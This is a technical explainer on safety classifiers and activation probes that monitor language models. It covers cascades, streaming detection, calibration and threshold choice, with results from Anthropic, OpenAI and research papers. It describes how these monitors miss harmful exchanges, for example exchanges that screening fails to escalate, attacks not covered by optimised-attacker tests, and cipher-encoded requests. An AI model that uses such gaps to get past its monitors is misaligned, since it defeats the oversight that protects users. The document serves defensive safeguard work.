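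The existing input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier without any changes, so no new training method was needed. One likely reason is that the instructions for Anthropic's 2025 input classifier already covered unfinished responses. The new arrangement needed about 50% more compute than the old pair, since a larger model now read the responses, but attackers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt.

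Access to the prompt can also make a classifier worse, if it learns to classify the prompt and ignore the response. This happened to the first version of HaloGuard 2.0. In its training data, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well by recognizing dangerous questions. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

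The classifier stopped only the harmful response in 13.9% of the pairs. It stopped both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never stopped only the safe one. When it stopped a harmful response, it typically did so about 40 tokens before the harm began. But it also stopped so many of the safe responses that it was evidently reacting to the prompt rather than predicting harm in the response. A worried parent who asks about a poison could therefore have a useful safety answer cut off in its first sentence.

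To correct this, Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 more responses, in which every safe response had an unsafe counterpart to the same prompt. They then averaged the weights of the old and new versions. Across six public test sets, the average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100, and false positives fell by 38%. The gain on new text is probably smaller, because they designed the extra data partly around the classifier's errors on those test sets. They did keep the test items themselves out of training.

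In an earlier round of the work, averaging also made the classifier worse at catching responses that turned harmful partway through. The retrained copy alone caught 72.6% of them, while the average of the two versions caught 47.6%. The averaged version had the better F1 score, 81.0 against 76.3, so a developer who looked only at F1 would choose it, even though detecting when an answer turns harmful is the main purpose of a streaming classifier.

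It isn't clear how far Anthropic's exchange classifier shares the tendency to block safe answers to alarming questions. It blocked 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the previous system, so seeing the prompt didn't lead to more blocking overall. But few ordinary users ask alarming questions, so this tendency would hardly affect the figure.

### Accuracy, streaming and size

Sharma and colleagues trained their input and output classifiers in two ways, once with a value head and once to write the verdict as the next token. Writing the verdict worked better for both, especially the input classifier. They suggest that this is closer to what a language model has already learned to do and lets the model use the written instructions that come with the task. A value head also adds new weights, which may fit the training examples too closely. They still chose the value head for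 the output classifier because it made streaming simpler to build.

Qwen3Guard shows a similar difference between its two versions, one that writes a verdict on a finished response and a streaming one that scores each token. On the same six test sets of English responses, the streaming version's average F1 was 2.5 to 3.1 points lower, depending on model size, according to the Qwen results that Lenin and colleagues list. Some of this gap may exist because a classifier that waits for the whole response has more text to judge, rather than because of the value head. Losing a few points of F1 seems reasonable if harmful text can be stopped before the user has read all of it.

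A larger classifier can make up some of the loss. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series and found that larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. In a separate test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, classifiers trained on more data also caught more attacks.

The output classifiers did better on attacks that used unfamiliar techniques than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues note that the techniques changed the prompts, which the output classifier does not receive. They also suspect that many of the unfamiliar attacks damaged the guarded model's answers, making those answers look more suspicious. The result is therefore weak evidence that an output classifier can detect new kinds of harmful answers.

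A larger classifier needs more compute for every token it reads, so the budget also limits its size. For its first round of outside testing, Anthropic built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to reduce the cost.

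## Cheaper detection with activation probes and two-stage screening

A separate classifier must process every token it checks, so it adds to the cost of every conversation, including harmless ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues built a monitor for cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they warn that a monitor as capable as the guarded model could double the cost. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The exchange classifier cost 50% more than the pair of input and output classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their 2026 comparison.

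They then reduced the compute needed in two ways. One was a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange (a prompt with its response) and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The other was a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the guarded model's activations as input instead of the text. The table gives each system's compute as a percentage of the rebuilt pair's.

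| System | What checks every exchange | Share escalated | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input and output classifiers** | Two language models | None | 100% |
| **Exchange classifier** | One language model | None | 150% |
| **Cascade of two language models** | The smaller model | About 10% | 27.8% |
| **Probe, then a language model** | The probe | About 5.5% | 3.5% |

These percentages compare the safeguards with each other, not with the guarded model. If the rebuilt pair also added 23.7% to inference costs, the last system would add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. This is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0.

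### Two thresholds in a cascade

A classifier that works alone needs a fairly high threshold, because every flag blocks an answer. In a cascade, a flag from the screening classifier only sends the exchange to the final classifier, so the developer can set the screening threshold low and accept many false positives. This also means a smaller, less accurate model is good enough for screening.

The screening threshold has to be low because the final classifier checks only the exchanges that the screening classifier escalates. If the screening classifier escalates 99% of harmful exchanges and the final classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 94% of harmful exchanges. If the screening classifier escalates only 80%, the cascade can't catch more than 80%, however good the final classifier is.

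In the version built from two language models, Cunningham and colleagues set the screening threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal attack tests. They set the final classifier's threshold so that the classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 10% of traffic reached the final classifier.

The screening model was about a third the size of the final one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and used about a third of the compute. If screening takes one unit of compute per exchange and the final check takes three, 100 exchanges take 100 units to screen and another 30 for the ten that get the final check. Screening therefore accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. To save much more, they needed a way to screen with less compute.

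The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the old exchange classifier, mainly because its final classifier was newer and ran on more efficient software. Even without screening, that combination used three times less compute than the old classifier. A developer who only adds a cascade to an existing classifier should therefore expect a smaller saving.

### What a linear probe computes

To write each token, the guarded model passes the text so far through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations. The model computes these numbers whether or not anyone monitors it. A linear probe turns them into a score as the value head on Anthropic's 2025 output classifier does, with a weighted sum and a sigmoid:

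$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. With three activations of 0.5, −1 and 2, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −0.4, the total is 1.2 and the score is about 0.77. A real probe does the same calculation with many thousands of activations.

The value head needs a whole second language model to produce its numbers, while the probe takes them from the guarded model.

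Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with a model that has 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe needs access to the guarded model's activations, so it suits a company that runs its own model but not a moderation service that receives only text. The developer also has to train a new probe for each guarded model, because activation patterns differ between models. The operation counts don't include this training. The extra work is probably modest, since Cunningham and colleagues used only about a quarter of their training data for the probe and found that more didn't help.

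### Training a probe to ignore harmless openings

A probe that scores each token separately can react to a single alarming word. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits (the totals before the sigmoid) over the latest 16 tokens during training:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose every token in a harmless answer has a logit of −4 except one, which has a logit of 6. Alone, that token would score 0.998. Averaging its logit with those of its 15 neighbours gives about −3.4, which is a score of 0.03.

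The averaging also delays detection. If an answer turns harmful and every token from then on has a logit of 6, the average doesn't rise above zero until the seventh harmful token. Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window. It mixes each new logit with the previous average, so the system stores only one number.

The second change to training deals with harmless openings. As with the 2025 output classifier, the training data has one label for each whole exchange, so an ordinary loss pushes the score for a harmless passage towards 0.5 if a harmful text and a harmless text both start with it. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe already thinks the text is:

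$$L = \sum_t w_t\, L_{\text{BCE}}(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The weights add up to 1, and τ controls how strongly they favour high logits. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1. If the probe gives the shared passage an average logit of −3 and the harmful instructions a logit of 4, each position in the passage gets about 1/1,100 of the weight of a position in the instructions when both appear in the harmful text. The probe can therefore score the passage as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the instructions a high score.

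The same weighting heavily penalizes a false alarm in a harmless text. Suppose such a text has 100 positions, where 99 have an average logit of −3 and one has a logit of 4. With equal weights, the loss would be about 0.09, hardly more than the 0.05 for a text with no false alarm. With the softmax weights, the position with the false alarm gets 92% of the weight and the loss is about 3.7. This larger penalty is useful in a streaming system because one flag can end the whole answer.

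The cumulative maximum in Anthropic's 2025 classifier had the same purpose. As τ approaches zero, the new loss also depends only on the highest-scoring position, but at τ = 1 several high-scoring positions can contribute.

Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 attack attempts by people whose earlier attempts were not in the training data. Each training change reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the two together worked best. A probe that read every layer of the guarded model let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers let through more. The real figure may be higher, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the harmful part.

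### Why a probe and a classifier make different errors

With each system set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe outperformed the small screening model from the earlier cascade and almost matched the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Setting the threshold on WildChat doesn't prevent this, because most chatbot users aren't asking about advanced chemistry. A probe that blocked answers on its own would therefore especially inconvenience scientists.

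Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the two logits, and nearly equal weights gave the best result. Averaging the two language-model classifiers helped much less. The researchers chose the best weights using the same attacks on which they measured the result, which makes every combination look better than it is, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

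Averaging classifiers' scores helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the systems ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. The two language-model classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the Haiku classifier. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The language-model classifiers have to process the text from scratch, while the probe uses activations that the larger guarded model has already computed.

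An experiment with encoded text supports this explanation. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on harmful requests written in simple ciphers. When the guarded model couldn't read the cipher, the probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was only about 60%, not much better than guessing. After the model was fine-tuned to read such text, the same probe reached up to 98.85% without retraining.

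Anthropic also claims that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The cipher experiment only partly supports this, because nobody designed those ciphers to fool the probe. He et al. say their evaluation does not fully cover attackers who optimize against the detector.

### The production system

The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 uses the probe twice. The probe first monitors every exchange, and when its score passes the screening threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two logits:

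$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose a pharmacology question gets a logit of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The combined logit is −0.25, which gives a score of 0.44. With a final threshold of 0.5, the user would get the answer. If the classifier logit were −1 instead, the combined logit would be 0.65 and the score 0.66, so the system would block the answer even though the classifier alone would have allowed it.

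The classifier can therefore correct many of the probe's false alarms, including some of the extra ones on harmless science. It can't detect a harmful exchange that the probe scored below the screening threshold, because it never receives that exchange.

Anthropic ran the system for a month, from 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it scored real traffic without controlling what users saw. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final rule flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. The system used about an eighth of the compute of the earlier cascade, mostly because screening now took almost none.

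In the offline tests, a similar combination stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. Almost all of the compute goes to the escalated exchanges, so a hundredfold saving means escalating only about 1% of all exchanges. At 5.5%, the saving compared with running the classifier on everything is about 18-fold.

Text length is an important difference between training data and real use. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts failed to generalize to long ones. Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations in their offline probe tests to 20,000 tokens, so those tests don't measure how well the probe works on longer ones.

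### False alarms from technical words

The probe's errors on harmless scientific text may come partly from its training loss. He et al. argue that a softmax weighting still lets a few high-scoring passages decide the result, so a probe can learn to react to technical terms. They say that adding harmless training data doesn't fully solve this, because Anthropic's probe already had plenty. Cunningham and Wei, two of He's co-authors, also worked on that probe.

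Their alternative keeps the 16-token windows but trains on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows in a text, so a text needs several suspicious windows, instead of one, to count as harmful. A second loss term penalizes harmless texts whose suspicious windows have very uneven logits. The researchers exempt harmful texts from this penalty because a harmful conversation may have dangerous passages in separate places.

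The requirement for eight windows is weaker than it sounds because the windows overlap. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so a single token with a very high logit raises 16 windows at once, and all eight of the highest windows can contain that token.

At a false positive rate of 1% on biology, the method still raised the true positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier streaming probes. It also raised AUROC from 97.40% to about 98.2%, removing 31.2% of the remaining error. A false positive rate of 1% is high for a public chatbot, and the improvement could be larger or smaller at a lower rate.

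He and colleagues measured performance on chemistry with a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates. The new method beat Anthropic's by 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the guarded model. When they compared the two changes, most of the gain came from averaging eight windows. The penalty for uneven logits added less than one point, and on at least two of the three models the results varied by more than that between training runs.

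He and colleagues also compared their probe with a fine-tuned language-model classifier on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The probe has about 262,000 parameters, while the classifier adds about 90 million. On the same version of AUROC, the two scored almost the same on biology (82.15% for the probe and 82.40% for the classifier). The probe scored much higher on chemistry (76.33% against 66.39%) but lower on a broader set of high-stakes conversations (66.50% against 74.00%). The researchers think the broader set was harder for a streaming probe because its conversations were much shorter and their labels followed looser definitions.

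The paper acknowledges that its probe still performs worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms. A chemist who discusses toxic compounds for an hour produces many suspicious windows, so requiring eight of them does little to prevent false positives.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes a cascade whose first tier checks only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity, while Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm. A routine question about cell division should therefore go to OpenAI's second tier, while Anthropic's probe would ideally not flag it. Recognizing a subject is easier than recognizing harm, so OpenAI's first tier probably misses less, but it escalates a lot of ordinary science and programming. OpenAI's account of the monitor doesn't include the share escalated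 or the cost.

OpenAI runs two kinds of topic classifier. One reads activations, and the other is an updated version of the classifier it used with earlier models. If either flags the text, the conversation goes to the second tier, the safety reasoner. Requiring only one flag leads to more escalations and fewer misses than requiring both, which makes sense when an escalation doesn't block anything.

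In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, which used the same two-tier design, OpenAI reports results for the whole system on a deliberately difficult test set. In biology, the system caught 87.7% of harmful prompts, 89.7% of harmful responses and 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity, it caught 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If the overall figure counts a conversation as caught when either check flags it, checking prompts as well as responses added 5.1 percentage points in biology but only 0.8 in cybersecurity. That would mean the two cybersecurity checks mostly miss the same conversations.

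## What a score of 0.85 means

A score of 0.85 means an 85% chance that the text is harmful only if the classifier is calibrated and the traffic is similar to the data used to calibrate it. Many guard models are poorly calibrated even on public test sets. Those sets also contain far more harmful text than real traffic does, so the chance that an exchange scoring 0.85 in real use is harmful can be well below 1%.

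### How researchers measure calibration

To check a classifier at 0.85, a developer can collect texts that scored about 0.85, have people label them and count the harmful ones. If 85 in 100 are harmful, the classifier is calibrated at that score. If only 60 are, it is overconfident.

The usual summary for all scores together is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers first turn each score into a verdict and a confidence. A score of 0.85 is a verdict of "harmful" with 85% confidence, and a score of 0.15 is a verdict of "harmless" with 85% confidence. They then sort the items into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of verdicts that were right:

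$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of items in bin m, N is the total, acc is the bin's accuracy and conf is its average confidence. Suppose a classifier judges 100 texts. It is 95% confident about 60 of them and judges 48 of those correctly (80%). It is 70% confident about the other 40 and judges 30 of those correctly (75%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 11%. Overconfidence and underconfidence both add to the error.

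A low ECE doesn't guarantee that high scores are reliable. Suppose 500 out of a million exchanges score 0.85, and none of those 500 is harmful. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the rest, its ECE is only 0.04%. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful. One that gave every exchange a score equal to the base rate would have an ECE of zero, but it couldn't tell a harmful exchange from a harmless one.

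### How large the errors are

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned over 90% confidence to most of their verdicts. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another.

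On prompts that used jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures are right, most of that calibration error must have come from confidence scores that were too low on prompts WildGuard classified correctly. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. A high threshold would therefore be risky, because harmful prompts that WildGuard classified correctly could still score below it.

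Newer guard models are not clearly better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. The table gives the ECE for six of the models.

| Guard model | Average | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaDA-Guard 8B** | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| **Llama Guard 3 8B** | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| **WildGuard 7B** | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
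| **Granite Guardian 3.2 5B** | 11.8% | 2.5% | 29.5% |
| **Llama Guard 4 12B** | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| **Qwen3Guard 8B** | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3, and much worse on average cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Llama Guard 3 got 0.47 and Llama Guard 4 got 1.69 (lower is better). A classifier that gave every text a score of 0.5 would get 0.69, so by this measure Llama Guard 4's scores were worse as probabilities than a constant 0.5. It still ranked harmful texts above harmless ones fairly well.

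Some of the measured error comes from disagreement about policy. Qwen3Guard did worst on OpenAI's moderation prompts, but Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, which is a poor fit for those prompts. A classifier can be confident and correct under its own policy and still look overconfident when it is scored against labels that follow a different one.

ECE also depends on how researchers run the test. On the XSTest prompts, many of which look dangerous but are harmless, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 13.9% in Liu's study and 7.7% in Lek's. Different instructions to the model or a different number of bins might explain the gap. A published ECE therefore describes how a model did in one particular test, not the model in general.

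Guard models may be overconfident partly because they react strongly to short phrases. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several models a tenth at a time and recalculated the score after each step. The scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase appeared. Liu and colleagues found something similar with almost no text. Llama Guard 3 put the probability of "safe" at 90.5% when the prompt was just a space, but at 53.1% when it was just the word "unsafe", even though the word is not a harmful request.

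Training can reduce the problem without removing it. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a method for making guard models' verdicts more stable when a text is paraphrased. The method cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on BeaverTails, a public set of prompts and responses. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 23% to 25% there.

Some services return a verdict without a score. If a developer treats every such verdict as certain, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the share of wrong verdicts. In the tests reported in *CorrectGuard* (2026), this was 30.7% for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, an open guard model from OpenAI, and 32.1% for Qwen3Guard 8B. Using another language model, Phi-4, to estimate whether each verdict was right lowered the ECE to 20.6% and 21.6%, but the estimates are still too inaccurate to use as probabilities.

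### Temperature scaling

If a classifier is overconfident in a consistent way, a developer can correct its scores without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before turning it into a score:

$$\text{new score} = \sigma(z / T)$$

For a guard model that writes a verdict, z is the difference between the logits of its two label tokens. Temperature scaling divides z by a constant, T, before converting it to a score. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. For example, a score of 0.85 has a logit of ln(0.85 / 0.15), or 1.73. With a temperature of 2, the logit becomes 0.87 and the score becomes 0.70. A score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and 0.60 becomes 0.55. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on a set of labelled examples.

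Temperature scaling doesn't change how responses rank against each other, so the classifier is no better at separating harmful text from harmless text. With T = 2, a threshold of 0.70 blocks the same responses that a threshold of 0.85 blocked before. A developer who forgets to lower the threshold from 0.85 would block only responses that used to score above about 0.97.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested temperature scaling on six general-purpose language models used as moderators. All six were overconfident, and the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.55. Scaling reduced the models' expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

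Temperature scaling cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that needed a temperature of 9, from 36.8% to 11.8%. The model still flagged 85% of harmless items, because scaling moved no score across 0.5. Before scaling, its calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. A developer can't see from an overall ECE which kind of item the model gets wrong. Four dedicated guard models that Hu tested started out better calibrated, with average ECEs of 7.6% to 17.8%, although one missed half of the harmful items.

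Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so both halves came from the same datasets. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest and applied them to other datasets, which is a harder and more realistic test. For responses, the average ECE fell for eight of the nine guard models, but by no more than 3.3 percentage points. The ninth, MD-Judge, had been the best calibrated, and its average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Temperature scaling therefore works best when the developer has labelled examples from the traffic the classifier will see.

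Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. It measures how a guard model scores an empty input and corrects for any bias towards one label. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 9.5% chance of being unsafe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 9.5 (90.5 divided by 9.5). A prompt that scored 0.30 would then score 0.80. The method lowered the average ECE of five of the six models tested on prompts, but raised it for seven of the nine tested on responses, with MD-Judge's rising to 33.3%. Since output classifiers score responses, the method seems a poor choice for them.

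Neither method helps much if a classifier gives almost every text a score of 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The label-only model had an ECE of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning model gave 99.8% of items a score at one end of the scale or the other, so a developer can barely adjust it by moving the threshold. The written reasoning probably determines the verdict before the model produces the label, so the label's probability is a poor measure of how close the case was.

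### When harm is rare

A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on a test set can still give scores that are far off in use. About half of Hu's test set was harmful, which is convenient for comparing models but very different from a chatbot's traffic. Suppose a classifier calibrated on data like this gives an exchange a score of 0.85, and only 1 in 10,000 exchanges in real traffic is harmful.

In the test data, every 85 harmful exchanges with this score came with 15 harmless ones. In real traffic, harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so 85 harmful exchanges with this score would come with 15 × 9,999, or about 150,000, harmless ones. The chance of harm is 85 in about 150,070, or roughly 0.06%. The same calculation works for any score s and base rate π:

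$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

P is the chance that the exchange is harmful. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, the score would have to reach 0.9999 before an exchange was as likely to be harmful as harmless.

LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and how probable it would be if it were safe. Lek and colleagues turn these two estimates into a probability that the text is unsafe by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A developer who knew the real base rate could use the formula above to correct the score.

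The formula also assumes that harmless texts in real traffic get high scores as often as harmless texts in the test set. This is probably too pessimistic, because test sets often include harmless items chosen to look dangerous, while most real requests are about ordinary things like emails and recipes. Even if ordinary harmless text reached 0.85 a hundred times less often than the test items did, the chance that a text with that score is harmful would still be only about 5%.

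Da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. It flagged 4,241 of the harmful prompts (73.6%) and 29 of the harmless ones (4.8%). Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, was therefore 4,241 out of 4,270, or 99.3%. This figure depends heavily on the base rate, since about 91% of the test prompts were harmful. With the same error rates, precision would be lower if harmful prompts were rarer.

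But nine in ten of the prompts in this benchmark were harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 were harmful, a million prompts would include 100 harmful ones, and the model would catch about 74 of them. It would also flag about 48,000 harmless prompts. Its precision would be about 0.15%, or one harmful prompt in every 650 flagged, even though it would recognize both kinds as well as before.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 29 false positives. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from 3.2% to 6.5%, which puts precision between 0.11% and 0.23%. They also deliberately chose many harmless prompts that resembled violations. If the false positive rate on ordinary prompts were 0.5%, precision would rise to about 1.5%.

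A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by having people label a few hundred real exchanges that scored close to 0.85. A random sample of traffic wouldn't work, because 10,000 exchanges would contain one harmful exchange on average, and it might not score near 0.85. The result would apply only to that classifier on that traffic, and the developer would have to repeat the labeling if either changed.

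### Scales that look alike

Scores from commercial products are harder to interpret because they measure different things. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes scores calibrated to reflect how likely the content is to match a category. OpenAI had earlier written in its documentation that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", according to a user who quoted it in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a thread on a forum for machine learning students. Both versions of the service returned numbers between 0 and 1, so a developer couldn't have told from the output that the meaning had changed.

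Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates how severe the content is. A message can be more likely than another to break a rule and still be less severe. For example, a classifier might assign a probability close to 1 that one message is a mild insult, and a probability of 0.2 that another contains instructions for a weapon.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, put four such products on one scale by converting each product's levels into numbers between 0 and 1, spaced evenly or nearly so. The table shows what a limit of 0.85 would catch after this conversion.

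| Product | What it returns | What reaches 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI moderation** | Any number from 0 to 1 | Scores of 0.85 or more |
| **Azure AI Content Safety** | Whole numbers from 0 to 7 | Levels 6 and 7 |
| **Google Model Armor** | Whole numbers from 0 to 3 | Level 3 |
| **Lakera Guard** | Five levels, from "unlikely" to "confident" | "Confident" only |

Level 6 on Azure's scale, the seventh of eight severity levels, becomes 0.857, which could be mistaken for a probability of about 86%. Lakera's "very likely" becomes 0.75 and falls below the limit. The conversion lets researchers compute the same statistics for every product, but the numbers still mean different things. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because they couldn't simply treat the scores as probabilities.

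Even if a score is a calibrated probability, its meaning depends on what the vendor's policy covers. OpenAI's "illicit" category includes shoplifting advice as well as drug recipes, so a score of 0.85 there doesn't mean an 85% chance of serious harm. The meaning also varies because some output classifiers predict whether the complete response will be harmful, while others estimate whether harmful content has already begun.

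According to OpenAI's forum announcement *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, calibration should let developers keep their thresholds when the company releases a new model. Calibration alone can't ensure this, though it is a reasonable aim within one product with a stable policy. Suppose two classifiers are both calibrated. The better one scores most weapons instructions at 0.95, while the weaker one scores both those instructions and some harmless chemistry at 0.60. A threshold of 0.85 would block most of the instructions with the better classifier and almost none with the weaker one.

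A threshold of 0.85 can't be reused from one classifier to another. A developer who replaces a classifier has to run the new one on labelled examples and choose a new threshold based on what it catches and what it wrongly blocks.

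## Choosing the threshold

The developer has to decide how high a classifier's score must be before the system blocks an exchange. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more legitimate ones. The classifier determines which combinations of missed harmful exchanges and blocked legitimate ones are possible. To choose among them, the developer has to judge how bad a missed weapons recipe is compared with a blocked chemistry question.

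### The trade-off curve

A developer with a set of labelled exchanges can try every threshold from 1 down to 0 and plot the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis). The points form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Both rates are zero at a threshold of 1, where the system blocks nothing, and close to 100% at 0, where it blocks almost everything. A good classifier's curve rises steeply at first, because most of the highest-scoring exchanges are harmful, and then flattens.

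The table shows three points on such a curve. All the numbers are invented. They describe 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges missed | Legitimate exchanges blocked | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.95** | 25 | 200 | 75% | 0.02% |
| **0.85** | 10 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% |
| **0.50** | 2 | 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 catches 15 more harmful exchanges and blocks 800 more legitimate ones, or about 53 wrongful blocks per extra catch. Lowering it further to 0.50 catches only eight more and blocks another 9,000, or about 1,125 per extra catch. The harmful exchanges that score below 0.85 look a lot like ordinary text, so the system can't catch them without also blocking many legitimate exchanges.

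Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.50 catches eight more harmful exchanges and adds 1,125 wrongful blocks per extra catch. A developer deciding whether to make that change needs this figure rather than the overall average at 0.50, which is about 102 wrongful blocks per harmful exchange caught. The average is much lower because it includes the exchanges already caught at 0.85.

AUROC, which many studies of probes report, is the area under this curve. It gives the same weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, although hardly any of that range would be acceptable in a chatbot. A classifier that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and everything from there on, would have an AUROC of 0.99 but be useless to a developer who can tolerate only 0.1%. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a language model's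 internal signals. Some had a high AUROC but caught few attacks of a particular type at a strict threshold. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a stated low false positive rate, separately for each type of attack.

Some classifiers have hardly any usable thresholds. One reasoning guard model, for example, gives nearly every text a score of 0 or 1. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, limiting false positives to 1% cut this model's true positive rate to about a tenth of its previous value.

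### What a miss and a wrongful block cost

If a developer can put a number on each kind of mistake, a simple rule gives the best threshold. Let p be the chance that an exchange is harmful, C_fn the cost of a miss and C_fp the cost of a wrongful block. Letting the exchange through has an expected cost of p × C_fn, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp. Blocking costs less when p × C_fn is greater than (1 − p) × C_fp, which rearranges to:

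$$p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp} + C_{fn}}$$

For a calibrated classifier, p is the score and the right-hand side is the threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.85 is correct only if a wrongful block is about 5.7 times as bad as a miss (0.85 / 0.15). If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold should be about 0.001 (1 / 1,001).

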